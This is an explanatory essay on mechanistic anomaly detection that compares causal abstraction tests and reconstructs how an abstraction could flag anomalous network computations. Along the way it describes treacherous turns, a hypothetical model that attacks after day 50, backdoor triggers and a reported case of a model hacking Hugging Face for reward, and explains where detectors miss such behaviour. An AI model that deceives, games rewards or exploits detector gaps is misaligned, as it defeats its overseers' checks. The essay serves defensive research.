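# Causal abstraction as a definition of mechanism for anomaly detection in neural networks

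## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a research problem in AI safety. The aim is to flag inputs on which a model produces its output by a mechanism it did not use on a set of reference inputs. The model is usually a neural network, a function made of many simple arithmetic steps whose numerical parameters, the weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer. As a result, nobody can look up why the network gave a particular output, and two outputs that look the same may have been produced in different ways. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of making AI systems act as people intend, set out the problem in late 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

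A detector of this kind needs some account of what a "mechanism" or a "reason" is. ARC's candidate was the heuristic argument, a form of reasoning weaker than proof. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Erik Jenner, Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels, April 2024) named abstractions as another candidate. These are simpler models that mirror a network's computation.

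### The detection task

Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, explained ordinary anomaly detection in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, using the example of a widget factory. The owner has no definition of a bad widget but knows that the average one is good, so he measures them all and withholds any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. This fails if bad widgets have the same measurements as good ones, and a capable AI system might well produce bad results that pass every check people can make. MAD therefore compares the computations that produce the outputs. It also differs from searching for strange inputs because, as ARC points out, a model might process an ordinary input abnormally or a strange one normally. For example, on Xu's account, a network that learned to add is not behaving anomalously when it is given larger numbers than any in its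 training data, as long as it still adds them with the same algorithm.

Jenner and colleagues give the task three parts:

- a model, in practice a neural network;
- a distribution of trusted inputs, on which the model's behaviour counts as normal by assumption;
- a distribution of untrusted inputs, each of which the detector has to class as normal or anomalous.

Whoever builds the detector has the model and a sample of trusted inputs. They may also have untrusted inputs, but they do not know which of these are anomalous. They therefore cannot use ordinary supervised learning, which would involve recording the network's activations (the numbers it computes at its intermediate steps) on inputs labelled normal or anomalous and training a classifier to tell the two apart. With confirmed examples of normal inputs only, many rules fit the data but give conflicting results on other inputs. For example,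 a rule that flags every input outside the trusted sample fits perfectly but is useless. The builder needs some basis besides the data for deciding which differences matter, and a definition of "mechanism" would provide it.

The authors admit that the field has no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. For now, researchers rely on intuitive judgments about example cases. The authors also grant that real developers might have a few anomalous examples or instances of failed tampering, and would certainly want to use them.

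### One output, two reasons

The standard illustration comes from ARC. A diamond sits in a vault with several cameras, and a machine-learning model is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. On every trusted input, the predicted images show the diamond, and the diamond does stay in the vault. On a new input, the predicted images show the diamond again, but either the diamond will stay or a thief will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to. The predicted images can be the same in both cases, so it is impossible to tell them apart from the output alone.

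Suppose the model makes its predictions by something like a simulation of physics. The explanation for the trusted cases is then that the cameras pick up light reflected from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the explanation no longer applies, because the picture stays the same only because the robber built the fake to match, not because the atoms stayed in place. If the robber feeds false images to the cameras, the explanation fails because light from the diamond no longer reaches them. ARC also considers a replica that is exact down to the last atom. The explanation fails here too, because it includes the fact that small disturbances leave the atoms in place, whereas the swap was an enormous disturbance engineered to leave the arrangement as it was. ARC even suggests that if a robber's action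 leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason, one could plausibly define that action as "not stealing the diamond".

In general, let f be a function that maps an input to a number, such as a score for whether the predicted images show a safe diamond. Over the trusted inputs, f has an average, E[f], and varies around it for reasons that someone has explained. For a new input x*, the problem is to determine how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from those same reasons and how much comes from something new.

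ARC also wanted to detect treacherous turns, in which a model behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal, and stops once it can pursue that goal openly. ARC hoped that different mechanisms would produce the good behaviour in training and the bad behaviour afterwards, even if those mechanisms involved the same parts of the network.

### Heuristic arguments

This depends on what counts as an explanation. ARC thinks proof, the strictest standard, is too demanding, because nobody should expect to prove from a complex predictor's weights that a diamond present at one moment is likely to be present at the next. A heuristic argument falls short of proof but supports an estimate of some quantity. It is defeasible, meaning that further considerations can change its conclusion. People making such arguments typically presume that two things are independent until there is a reason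 to think they are related.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Mike Winer, ARC, 2026) mentions the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as one example. Numbers near n are prime about one time in ln n. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about one time in (ln n)², and adding this up over all n gives infinitely many pairs. Further considerations change the estimate. If n is an odd prime, n + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. But n is also not a multiple of three (unless it is 3 itself), so n + 2 is a multiple of three half the time instead of a third of the time, which lowers the chance somewhat. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but the argument explains why one would expect it to be true.

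Winer uses another example to show how heuristic estimation differs from sampling. Let λ(i) be +1 if the number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and let S be the average of λ over the numbers up to 2³⁰, roughly a billion. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers at random and their λ values add up to 40. Sampling puts S at about 40/1,000, or 0.04, by assuming that the unseen numbers resemble the seen ones. The heuristic estimator presumes that λ is +1 half the time and that its value at one number carries no information about its value at another. Its estimate starts at zero, and after the same 1,000 checks it is 40/2³⁰, about 0.00000004. This estimate could be terrible if the presumption of independence is false, but ARC claims that adding some further argument would then repair it.

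The approach is attractive for safety because it does not assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. A system that behaves well only under observation exploits exactly that assumption. To define a "reason", ARC proposed finding an explanation of the model's behaviour on trusted inputs and then testing, on each new input, whether the explanation still applies. In the interview with Filan, Xu gave the example of a system that checks the date, cooperates before day 50 and attacks people from day 50 on, with training covering only the first 40 days. Any argument for why the system never attacks in training has to include the claim that the date check always comes out the same way. On day 50 that claim is false, so the detector can raise an alarm even though nobody has told it what an attack looks like. Xu himself noted that a system that had only seen dates before 2024 would depend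 in the same way on the year being earlier than 2024, and the same rule would flag it on New Year's Day for no good reason. The proposal therefore depends heavily on how finely the explanation specifies the conditions under which it holds.

### Where ARC's programme stands

In 2022 ARC divided the work into three problems: formalizing heuristic arguments, using them for anomaly detection, and finding them for real networks. It thought the third would be quite difficult, with a good chance of being impossible. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the organisation reorganised its research in 2025 around the more concrete goal of beating random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks. One result is an algorithm that uses the weights of a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of network, to estimate its average output over random inputs with less computation than sampling.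 The algorithm's accuracy is averaged over random choices of the weights.

Anomaly detection has since become a lower priority for ARC. Winer lists it last among the five ingredients of ARC's plan, labels it optional, and says work on it is "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it, and that he could not begin to say how it would work. He is speaking for himself, not for ARC, and reports that many of his colleagues are still optimistic.

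The latest account is *Returning to ARC* (2026) by Paul Christiano, who has come back to lead the organisation. It dates from the second half of the year, since it refers to a July incident in which a model tried to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get reward. Christiano opens by saying that ARC will look for mechanistic explanations of network behaviour and use them to "detect and address misalignment". His plan is to find explanations for how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave in new conditions, and use the predictions to define a better loss function (the score that training tries to minimise). The plan does not include flagging individual inputs. Christiano comes closest to that in a footnote, where he says he still believes that explanations would help to define loss functions in terms of the causes of observed regularities.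 He adds that ARC has not spent much time on this recently because the bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its labour obsolete.

The two accounts suggest that ARC still wants to use its explanations for detection, but no longer organizes its research around that goal. ARC has no definition of "reason" to offer a developer who wants a detector today.

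### The 2024 proposal and its origin

Jenner and colleagues wrote their list of twelve project ideas to complement ARC's theory. They wanted harder benchmarks and better methods, and said they were not looking for a principled definition of "reasons". Even so, they proposed a candidate definition in a two-sentence entry on abstractions, or causal abstractions, which they wrote seem "a reasonable candidate for formalizing 'reasons' or 'mechanisms'". Abstractions ultimately seemed less general to them than heuristic arguments, but they saw "tractable ways of using them for MAD at scale right now" and wanted to explore these.

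The entry contains no algorithm or result. It does not specify what the tractable ways are, how large a network "at scale" means, or what would count as success. Later, the same post describes methods inspired by causal scrubbing or causal abstractions as seemingly natural candidates for MAD, again without details. The claim of tractability therefore reflects only what three researchers expected in April 2024, and any support for it has to come from elsewhere.

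The idea appeared fourteen months before the project list, in Jenner's February 2023 post *Research agenda: Formalizing abstractions of computations*. Jenner wanted a general theory of abstractions, meaning descriptions of a computation that leave out irrelevant detail. Pseudocode, for example, can include the step "sort this list" without specifying the sorting method. The theory would have to cover neural networks, but the abstractions would not have to make sense to people. Anomaly detection was one of his reasons for not requiring this, because a detector only has to establish whether the network uses the same mechanism as before. He suggested that abstractions could define what it means for "mechanisms" to "explain" an output, but added that he had not thought about this much yet. He had worked on the agenda for about two months, and the post has no theorems or experiments. He also wrote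 that he would not be shocked to end up with a view like mechanistic anomaly detection.

ARC suggested twice in its 2022 post that causal scrubbing might supply a notion of explanation that could serve the same purpose as heuristic arguments, though it expected the two approaches to run into similar difficulties. Causal scrubbing, devised at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests whether a proposed account of a network's inner workings holds up. Jenner took up the connection, counting causal scrubbing and abstractions as two candidates for defining when a mechanism explains a behaviour. He thought it should be possible to express causal scrubbing within his own framework, but had not worked out how. The origins of the 2024 entry are thus fairly clear, with ARC posing the question and Jenner proposing abstractions as one of several possible answers.

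### What "less general" could mean

Jenner and colleagues do not explain how abstractions are less general than heuristic arguments. The closest thing to an explanation is a tentative suggestion in Jenner's earlier agenda, which starts from the Curry–Howard correspondence. This result in logic matches propositions with types of programs, and proofs of a proposition with programs of the matching type. If programs correspond to proofs, a simplified program should resemble a simplified proof. A simplified proof is shorter than the full one, approximates it in some sense, and might give a good high-level account of why the conclusion is true, which is close to the description of a heuristic argument. Abstractions would then be one kind of heuristic argument among others, and so less general.

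Jenner offers this suggestion only as a reason to suspect a connection, and he does not construct a heuristic argument from an abstraction even in a toy case. He thinks abstractions of proofs are probably not quite the kind of heuristic argument that ARC is studying, and he notes that they might not be defeasible. The second reservation seems more serious. The arguments about primes came with an estimate and a way for each new consideration to shift it. An abstraction is a proposed simplification that matches the network's computation well or badly, and the idea includes no rule for how a further fact should change a conclusion drawn from it.

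Two other readings are interpretation and go beyond anything the authors wrote. The first is that heuristic arguments apply to any quantity that can be defined mathematically, such as the density of twin primes, whereas an abstraction needs a computation whose steps it can represent.

The other matters more for detection. An abstraction explains a behaviour through a smaller computation with a matching structure, but some behaviours may be explainable even though no such computation underlies them. A suggestive example is ARC's estimator for multilayer perceptrons, which accounts for a network's average output by following the statistics of the activations from layer to layer. It works for typical random weights, where there is no reason to expect a smaller algorithm inside the network. If part of a trained network's normal behaviour is also a sum of many small effects with no simpler structure,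 an abstraction will either leave that part out or grow until it is nearly as large as the network. A detector built on the abstraction would lack an explanation of that part, and could not distinguish a change in it from ordinary variation.

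## When does a simpler model correctly describe a network's mechanism?

Abstractions can define mechanisms only if we can tell correct abstractions from incorrect ones. Three tests for this, developed mostly independently, come from Atticus Geiger and his collaborators at Stanford, from Redwood Research, and from Jenner's 2023 agenda. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) puts all three into a common notation and concludes that they give different results about which abstractions are correct.

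### Networks as causal models

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the variables that directly influence it (its parents). An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a chosen value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

A neural network fits this description exactly. Its activations are the variables, and the rule for each one is the arithmetic that computes it from earlier activations. The model is deterministic because the same input always produces the same activations. A researcher intervenes by overwriting an activation while the network is running and letting the computation continue. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), which gives the current version of the Stanford theory, notes that researchers can measure and change these variables perfectly, unlike those of the weather, a brain or an economy. In that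 sense, they already know every low-level causal fact about a network. The hard part is finding a smaller model that is faithful to those facts.

Let L be the network written as a graph of computational steps, and let H be a smaller graph proposed as an explanation of it. Each node in H has a matching node in L. A translation map, τ, turns the activations of the node in L into the value of its match in H. For example, τ might turn four numbers in L into a yes or no in H.

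Someone also has to decide what counts as a node of L. Single neurons are often a poor choice, because one neuron can help to represent several concepts. Geiger and colleagues give a toy model in which two variables store two binary inputs along axes tilted by 20 degrees. Neither variable matches either input, but rotating the axes back gives two variables that match the inputs. The 2025 theory therefore allows any reversible transformation of the activations before the comparison with H. The 2023 comparison takes L as given.

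### The causal abstraction condition

Write L_i(x) for the values of all the nodes in L when the network runs on input x under an intervention i. Let τ(i) be the translated intervention, which sets the matching nodes in H to the translated values, and write H_τ(i)(x) for the resulting values in H. Then H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention i and every input x,

τ(L_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(x).

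On the left, we intervene in the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, then run H. The two results must agree at every node of H, including the intermediate ones. τ must leave the output node's value unchanged, since otherwise it could translate every output to the same value and H would not need to explain anything.

The 2023 and 2025 versions treat the nodes that H leaves out differently. Jenner and colleagues include interventions on those nodes and require that these interventions make no difference to H, so H can omit only irrelevant nodes. Geiger and colleagues consider only interventions on activations that have a counterpart in H, which lets H skip intermediate steps. They also let a node of H match a group of variables in L.

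Checking the full condition would require a translation map for every node and a run for every possible intervention. The Stanford test and Jenner's test each check a weaker condition. Redwood's test, causal scrubbing, is weaker in some ways but stricter in one, so it may reject an H that meets the full condition.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

The Stanford test avoids translation maps by using interchange interventions, which take their values from real inputs. A researcher picks a base input and one or more source inputs, runs the network on the base input, and replaces the activations of some nodes with the ones they take on a source input. The researcher then makes the same replacement in H, using the values that the matching nodes of H take on the same source input.

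Geiger and colleagues illustrate causal abstraction with a network that receives four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct output is True if the first pair and the last pair both match, or if neither does. The simpler model H has one node that checks whether the first two shapes are equal, another that checks the last two, and an output node that checks whether the two answers agree. In the network L, four neurons in the first hidden layer correspond to the first check and four others to the second.

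Suppose the base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the output is False. The source input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, and its second pair matches. Copying the second group of four neurons from the source run into the base run should make the network behave as if both pairs matched. The same replacement in H changes its output to True, and the network's output also changes to True.

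There are 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 of a base and two sources. The paper's accompanying code confirms that H is an abstraction of this network over all of these interventions. This is expected, because the network's weights were set by hand to implement H. When a network is trained on the same task, you can't tell from its weights whether it uses this algorithm. But earlier work by Geiger's group found that H describes such a network after a learned rotation of its hidden activations.

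Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of random interchange interventions after which L and H give the same output. It compares only outputs because these already have the same form in both graphs. Each run takes time proportional to the size of the graphs, but an intervention can replace values at any combination of matched nodes, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Jenner and colleagues think a fairly small sample is probably enough, though they are not sure how much of the benefit it keeps.

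Geiger and colleagues treat this accuracy as one of many possible measures of approximate abstraction. Defining such a measure requires choosing how to score the similarity of two results, how often each intervention should occur, and how to summarise the scores. For example, an H that fails rarely but badly would score much worse on the worst case than on the average.

The test also needs someone to propose H and its matching nodes. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges this as a clear limitation, since researchers who test the wrong proposals may miss real structure.

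### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* also replaces activations with those from other inputs, but it intervenes only in L. H determines which replacements should not reduce the network's performance. If they do reduce it, something is wrong with H.

In Redwood's example, the input includes three numbers. According to H, node A of the network represents whether the first number is greater than 3, node B represents whether the second is, and node D represents whether at least one of them is. Under H, node C and the third number are irrelevant. If two inputs have the numbers (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number is greater than 3 in both, so replacing A's activation on one input with its activation on the other should not matter. The same is true of D but not of B, because the second number is greater than 3 only in the first input. Since C is supposed to be irrelevant,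 its activation can come from any input.

Redwood prefers replacing an activation with one from a random input to the common practice of setting it to zero or to its average. Setting it to zero or to its average can put the network in a state it never reaches on real inputs, so a drop in performance might come from the unusual state and not from the loss of information. An activation from a random input falls within the usual range of values but is unrelated to the current input.

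The algorithm first, in effect, turns the graph into a tree by copying every node that feeds into more than one later node. It then makes as many of the permitted replacements as it can, working back from the output to the inputs. Suppose A feeds into B and C, B feeds into C and D, and C feeds into D. There are three paths from A to D: A–B–D, A–B–C–D and A–C–D. In the original graph, if both B and C are replaced, D no longer depends on A, so D never depends on more than two different inputs. The tree has two copies of B, one for each path through B, and each copy can take its value from a different input, so D can depend on three inputs at once.

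Because of this copying, scrubbing can produce combinations of activations that no intervention on the original graph would produce, and it can expose errors that the other tests miss. But the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of H, and so can the time needed to compute a single scrubbed output. Following only a small random part of the tree would be faster, but Jenner and colleagues do not know whether it would still expose those errors.

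The test then compares the network's average output, usually the loss, with and without the replacements. Errors can cancel in the average, whereas interchange intervention accuracy scores each run separately.

Redwood Research concedes that causal scrubbing cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis. It tests whether inputs that are equivalent at a node of H are also equivalent at the matching node of L, which is weaker than testing whether the activation represents what H assigns to it. Geiger and colleagues add that scrubbing does not establish any correspondence between interventions in the two graphs, because it never intervenes in H. They therefore describe it with a model of only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether scrubbing has been applied. On this reading, a good score shows that the behaviour survives a certain pattern of replacements, but is only indirect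 evidence for the intermediate steps in H.

### Locally consistent abstractions

Jenner's test uses explicit translation maps and checks one computational step at a time. Let X be a node of H, let Π(X) be its match in L, and let f_X and f_Π(X) be the functions that compute these nodes from their parents. H is a locally consistent abstraction if, for every node X and all activations a of the parents of Π(X),

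f_X(τ(a)) = τ(f_Π(X)(a)).

We can translate the parents' activations and then compute the step in H, or compute the step in L and then translate the result. In the network that compares shapes, for instance, we could translate the activations of the two groups of four neurons into two yes-or-no answers and check whether they agree, or let the network finish and read off the output. The two results should be the same, and any gap between them is the consistency error for that step.

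The test therefore compares intermediate values as well as outputs, but it measures only the immediate effect of setting a node's parents. The parents' activations can all come from one input or each from a separate input. The translation maps can be learned instead of specified in advance, and H passes if any suitable set of maps exists, as long as outputs stay unchanged.

The check takes time proportional to the size of L and H. Learning the maps takes more time, though perhaps only slightly more if linear maps are enough and H is much smaller than the network. In the worst case, learning them is infeasible. Suppose a node in L holds a scrambled version of the input that is easy to compute but practically impossible to unscramble, and the matching node in H holds the original input. The correct map exists, but no training procedure can be expected to find it.

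If the local equation held exactly for all possible inputs, the full causal abstraction condition would follow. In practice, researchers test the equation approximately and on a limited set of inputs, which can make a large difference. Suppose L simulates a double pendulum, a chaotic system, with 64-bit numbers, and H runs the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. Each step of H is nearly right, so the sum of the local errors is small. But over a long enough run, the rounding errors grow until the two simulations end in completely different places, and H fails both output-based tests. Whether H is a good account of L depends on whether one wants to know how the system works or where it will end up.

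### Where the tests disagree

An H that satisfies the full causal abstraction condition also passes the local test and the Stanford test. Jenner and colleagues think there are probably no other such implications between the methods, although they did not write out a counterexample for every pair. Their comparison includes three kinds of faulty H that divide the tests:

| Fault in H | Full causal abstraction | Interchange intervention accuracy | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
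|---|---|---|---|---|
| It contains an invented circuit that does not affect the output | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| It omits one of two duplicate circuits | Fails | Fails | Fails | Often passes |
| It only copies the input from node to node | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |

A test that compares only outputs does not detect invented circuits in the simpler model. In the extreme case where the network L and the simpler model H both output a constant, H can contain any circuit before its output node and still pass. A preference for simpler explanations might rule out some of these circuits, but Jenner and colleagues do not know whether it would rule out all of them.

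Suppose the network L contains two copies of a circuit and averages their results, while the simpler model H includes only one. On ordinary inputs the copies agree, so the average can be computed from either one, and each step of H matches the network when checked separately. An interchange intervention on the included copy alone moves the network's output only halfway to the value that H gives. Scrubbing runs the omitted copy on a random input, which raises the loss.

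The copying H has a node for every node of L, but each one only stores its parents' values. Under this H, every piece of information matters at every node, so scrubbing replaces nothing and the network's performance cannot fall. The other tests also require H to produce the network's output, which this H fails to do because it only stores a copy of the input.

### A majority vote among five nodes

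Early versions of the Stanford method replaced only one node at a time. Jenner and colleagues constructed an example to show why this is not enough. L has five nodes that each check whether the input is between 5 and 10, and it outputs the majority answer. H also has five nodes, but two check only whether the input is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and one makes the full check. H outputs True if at least four of its nodes are true. It misdescribes four of the five nodes, yet it gives the same output as L on every input.

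Replacing a single node does not reveal the mistake. In L, the other four copies still match and determine the output by majority. In H, if the base input is between 5 and 10, at least four nodes remain true. If it is outside that range, only two nodes were true before the replacement, and replacing one can raise this to three at most. The outputs of L and H therefore match for every single-node replacement.

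Replacing two nodes is enough to make H and L give different outputs. Suppose the base input is 7 and we replace both "at least 5" nodes with their values on input 1. H and L then each have three true nodes. H outputs False because it needs four, while L outputs True because three is a majority.

Scrubbing finds the mistake too. Let the possible inputs be 1, 7 and 18, with equal probability. L outputs True only for 7, so its average output is 1/3. The scrubbed output depends on the base input:

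- **Input 1.** The "at least 5" nodes are false, and no other input makes them false, so the two matching copies in L have to run on 1 and return False. The copy that matches the full check can run on 1 or 18 and returns False either way. With three copies false, the output is False.
- **Input 18.** The same happens with the "at most 10" nodes, so the output is again False.
- **Input 7.** The "at least 5" nodes are true for both 7 and 18, so each of the two matching copies runs on one of these at random. It returns True on 7 and False on 18. The copies that match the "at most 10" nodes run on 7 or 1, with the same odds. The fifth copy always runs on 7 and returns True. A majority needs at least two of the four random copies to return True, which happens in 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 of the 16 equally likely cases.

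The scrubbed average is therefore 1/3 × 11/16 = 11/48, or about 0.23 instead of 0.33.

If L and H receive the same inputs, we can rule out this H by comparing intermediate values, without any replacements. Geiger and colleagues construct translation maps by running each input through both graphs and pairing the values at matching nodes. Each copy in L returns False on both 1 and 18, but an "at least 5" node in H is false on 1 and true on 18. The map would have to translate L's False as both false and true, which no function can do, so H cannot be an abstraction of L.

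### How strict should the test be?

Jenner doubts that it would be wise to accept H only if it passes all of the tests. A stricter test makes acceptable explanations larger and harder to find, and he thinks researchers understand the benefits of strictness very poorly. They hope that an H that passes a strict test will also hold on new kinds of input, but they do not know how far this is true. He also expects the tests to give similar results much of the time. The disagreements above come from constructed examples, which do not show how often the tests would disagree on trained networks.

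The global and local tests differ on what it means to explain a network's behaviour on a particular set of inputs. The global tests are meant to find an H that contains every mechanism relevant to the output, while the local test is meant to find one that is sufficient to produce the output and contains no mechanism absent from the network. If two circuits always agree on the inputs in question, Jenner finds it unclear whether the second is "important for the output". It becomes important only when someone intervenes, and a person who cares only about real inputs may have no reason to do so.

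A test that is too strict could harm anomaly detection, because the explanation is supposed to fail on some new inputs. For example, part of the network might take the same value on every trusted input but a different value on some other inputs. The local test can accept an H that treats this part as a constant. The other tests mix activations from different inputs, which can put later parts of the network into states that no single trusted input would produce. These states can activate a normally dormant mechanism, and H then fails unless it includes that mechanism.

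Xu describes a system that attacks from day 50. If H treats the date check as a constant, H stops matching the network on day 50, and a detector can flag the mismatch. If the test forces H to include the date check and the resulting attack, H still describes the network correctly on day 50, so the detector misses the attack.

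## How can an abstraction be turned into an anomaly detector?

A detector needs a score for each input, and the local test is the most direct way to get one. Jenner and colleagues' 2024 project list gives no algorithm, so the procedure below is an unpublished reconstruction from the definition of local consistency.

### A reconstructed procedure

1. Choose which activations count as nodes of the network graph L, and choose a shape for the abstraction H. For a network with 24 layers, H might be a chain of six nodes, one for every fourth layer, each holding 20 numbers where the layer holds thousands.
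2. Run L on the trusted inputs and record the activations. Then train the translation maps τ and the steps of H together to make the consistency error as small as possible. The map for the output node stays fixed, so H has to predict the network's actual output.
3. Run L once on each new input x and add up the consistency errors over all nodes X of H:

   s(x) = Σ_X d( f_X(τ(a_pa(X))), τ(a_X) )

Here a_X is the activation in L that corresponds to X, a_pa(X) are the activations that correspond to X's parents, f_X is the step that computes X in H, and d is a distance measure, such as the squared difference.
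4. Compute s for some trusted inputs not used in training, and set the threshold at, say, the 99th percentile of these scores. About 1% of further trusted inputs will then trigger false alarms. Scores on the training inputs would make the threshold too low, because the maps have already been fitted to them.

*cupbearer*, Jenner's Python library for comparing detectors, trains and tests in the same order. Its worked example uses a network that has learned to classify handwritten digits, but also to label any image with a white pixel in the top left corner as a zero. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The detector trains on clean images only, then scores a mix of clean and triggered ones. Researchers can also score images with a different oddity, such as added noise, to check that the detector does not flag them. The detector here uses the Mahalanobis distance,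 which measures how far the activations lie from their average, relative to how much they normally vary. A detector based on an abstraction would instead test whether the activations at one step still follow from those at the step before.

Local checks suit large models because they need only one ordinary run of the network. The other tests evaluate H over many runs with replaced activations, so scoring a single input would require rerunning it many times with activations from other inputs. Local errors also don't compound, as in the double-pendulum example, so a slight mismatch in an early layer can't grow until it looks like an anomaly. The separate terms of s(x) also show where in the network the mismatch occurred.

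Nobody has to understand H to run the detector, since it only compares numbers. *Research agenda* points to a precedent in theorem proving and model checking (the automatic verification of systems), where programs use abstractions that no person needs to read. But an alarm then comes without an explanation. As a partial remedy, the project list notes that many detectors can identify what was unusual about the activations, such as a very large component in one direction. Researchers could then study that component to decide whether the anomaly was harmful.

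### A network that computes "A or B"

ARC's 2022 list of test cases includes a language model that outputs "yes" when asked whether at least one of two propositions is true. It may do so because it classifies the first as true or because it classifies the second as true. *MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes, turns this type of case into a detection task by leaving the second reason out of the trusted inputs. A good explanation of the trusted answers should then fail on inputs where the second reason produces the answer.

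In a toy example, a network receives two true-or-false values, A and B, stores each as an activation (1 for true, 0 for false), and outputs "A or B". In the vault example, A could mean that the diamond is in place, B could mean that someone is feeding the cameras a false picture, and the output could mean that the cameras show a diamond. On trusted inputs, A varies but B is always false.

The simplest H that fits the trusted inputs has the rule "output equals A". On the four possible inputs it gives these results:

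| A | B | Network's output | H's output | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | False | No |
| True | False | True | True | No |
| False | True | True | False | Yes |
| True | True | True | True | No |

The detector catches the false picture when the diamond is gone but misses it when the diamond is still there, because H then predicts the right output. This is a missed anomaly by the definition of MAD, since B is active on that input and was never active on a trusted one, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the diamond is safe.

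One could try to catch it by adding to H a node for B with the rule "always false", and having the output node compute "A or B". If τ translates B's activation correctly, every input with B true produces a mismatch at the new node, so the detector flags both bottom rows.

However, τ has to be learned from inputs on which B is never true. On those inputs, a map that always returns "false" does as well as one that decodes B's activation correctly. Training may even favour the useless map. Suppose B's activation b on trusted inputs is zero plus a little noise with variance σ², and τ(b) = wb for some weight w. The rule at the new node always gives 0, so the average squared error is w²σ², which is smallest when w = 0. Training therefore pushes w towards 0, which removes τ's dependence on b. When B later becomes true, the new node's value is still "false", and the detector gives the same results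 as in the table.

*MAD Agenda* raises the same objection to probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. If the second cause never occurs in the training data, there is no particular reason to expect a probe to respond when it does occur.

The project list suggests that, instead of settling on one explanation, the detector could search for any explanation that fits the trusted data but fails on the new input, and raise an alarm if it finds one. In the toy case, the map that reads B correctly is such an explanation, so the search would flag both inputs on which B is true. But the search has to stay within a limited set of explanations. With enough freedom, it could always find one that fits every trusted input and fails on the new one, so the detector would flag every new input.

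### Normal relative to which inputs?

A causal abstraction that holds under all interventions has to use the rule "output equals A or B", because setting B to true while A is false changes the network's output. This abstraction matches the network on all four inputs, so it flags none of them, just as an H that includes Xu's date check misses the attack on day 50.

For anomaly detection, then, "the mechanism" must mean the one at work on the trusted inputs, and H need not hold on other inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) also defines normality relative to a training environment, and uses a model's internal features to flag inputs that differ substantially from it.

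Jenner is unsure whether a duplicate circuit is "important for the output", and the same doubt applies to B. B's part of the network makes no difference on the trusted inputs, so it is unclear whether a correct explanation should mention it. *Research agenda* gives another example of how an explanation can depend on the inputs. A network may contain a circuit that detects trees, but if all the network's inputs are white noise, it is much less clear that "tree detector" still meaningfully describes that circuit.

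The choice of inputs also affects the score. Jenner expected that an approximate theory would need a probability distribution over inputs, and that each step of H would then give probabilities for the next value instead of a single prediction. A detector could score each step as the negative logarithm of the probability that H assigned to the value that occurred. A small deviation at a node that normally follows its rule closely could then raise the score more than a large deviation at a node that normally varies a lot.

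The trusted inputs may also fail to show which of two variables causes the output. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives an example with two inputs, X₁ and X₂. The network copies X₁ to an intermediate variable X₃ and from there to the output X₅, and X₂ has no effect on the output. Only the input pairs (0,0) and (1,1) occur. The proposed abstraction is a chain, Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃, in which each node copies the one before it. Y₂ and Y₃ correctly correspond to X₃ and X₅, but Y₁ corresponds to X₂ instead of X₁.

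This abstraction passes the causal test on the two permitted pairs. For example, on input (0,0), setting X₃ to 1 in the network and setting Y₂ to 1 in the chain both give (0,1,1) for X₂, X₃ and X₅. The mistake appears only when the inputs differ. On (1,0), the chain predicts (0,0,0) for these nodes, while the network gives (0,1,1).

A detector built on this chain would raise an alarm on (1,0), even though the network copied X₁ to the output as it always does. So missing variation in the trusted data can cause false alarms as well as missed anomalies.

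One reply to the puzzle was that an explanation should include the conditions under which it holds, here X₁ = X₂. The puzzle's author answered that adding this condition makes the chain's predictions correct but does not make the chain a good account of the mechanism. The condition would not help a detector either, since a rule that flags every input with X₁ ≠ X₂ detects unusual inputs rather than unusual mechanisms. Another reply was that, for any abstraction and any finite set of inputs, one can construct a network that the abstraction fits on all of those inputs but not on some other input. The author agreed and concluded that researchers need to think harder about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable.

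### Ruling out trivial abstractions

Low consistency error on trusted inputs is not enough to make H useful. *Research agenda* describes two abstractions that are perfectly consistent with any computation but uninformative. One is the full computation, with τ leaving every activation unchanged. The other has a single state, so τ maps everything to that state and every step goes from it to itself. As detectors, both would give every input a score of zero.

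Jenner therefore also required the abstraction to be as small as possible, by some measure of size or complexity, and to help predict the aspects of the output that matter. He thought these requirements, together with consistency, might be enough, but admitted that their vagueness hid much of the difficulty.

In the reconstructed procedure, the map at the output node is fixed, so H has to predict the real output. It computes that output from the translated values one step earlier, so those values must carry the information it needs. They must in turn follow from the values before them, and so on back to the input. Because each node's size is limited, H must discard any information it does not need for these computations.

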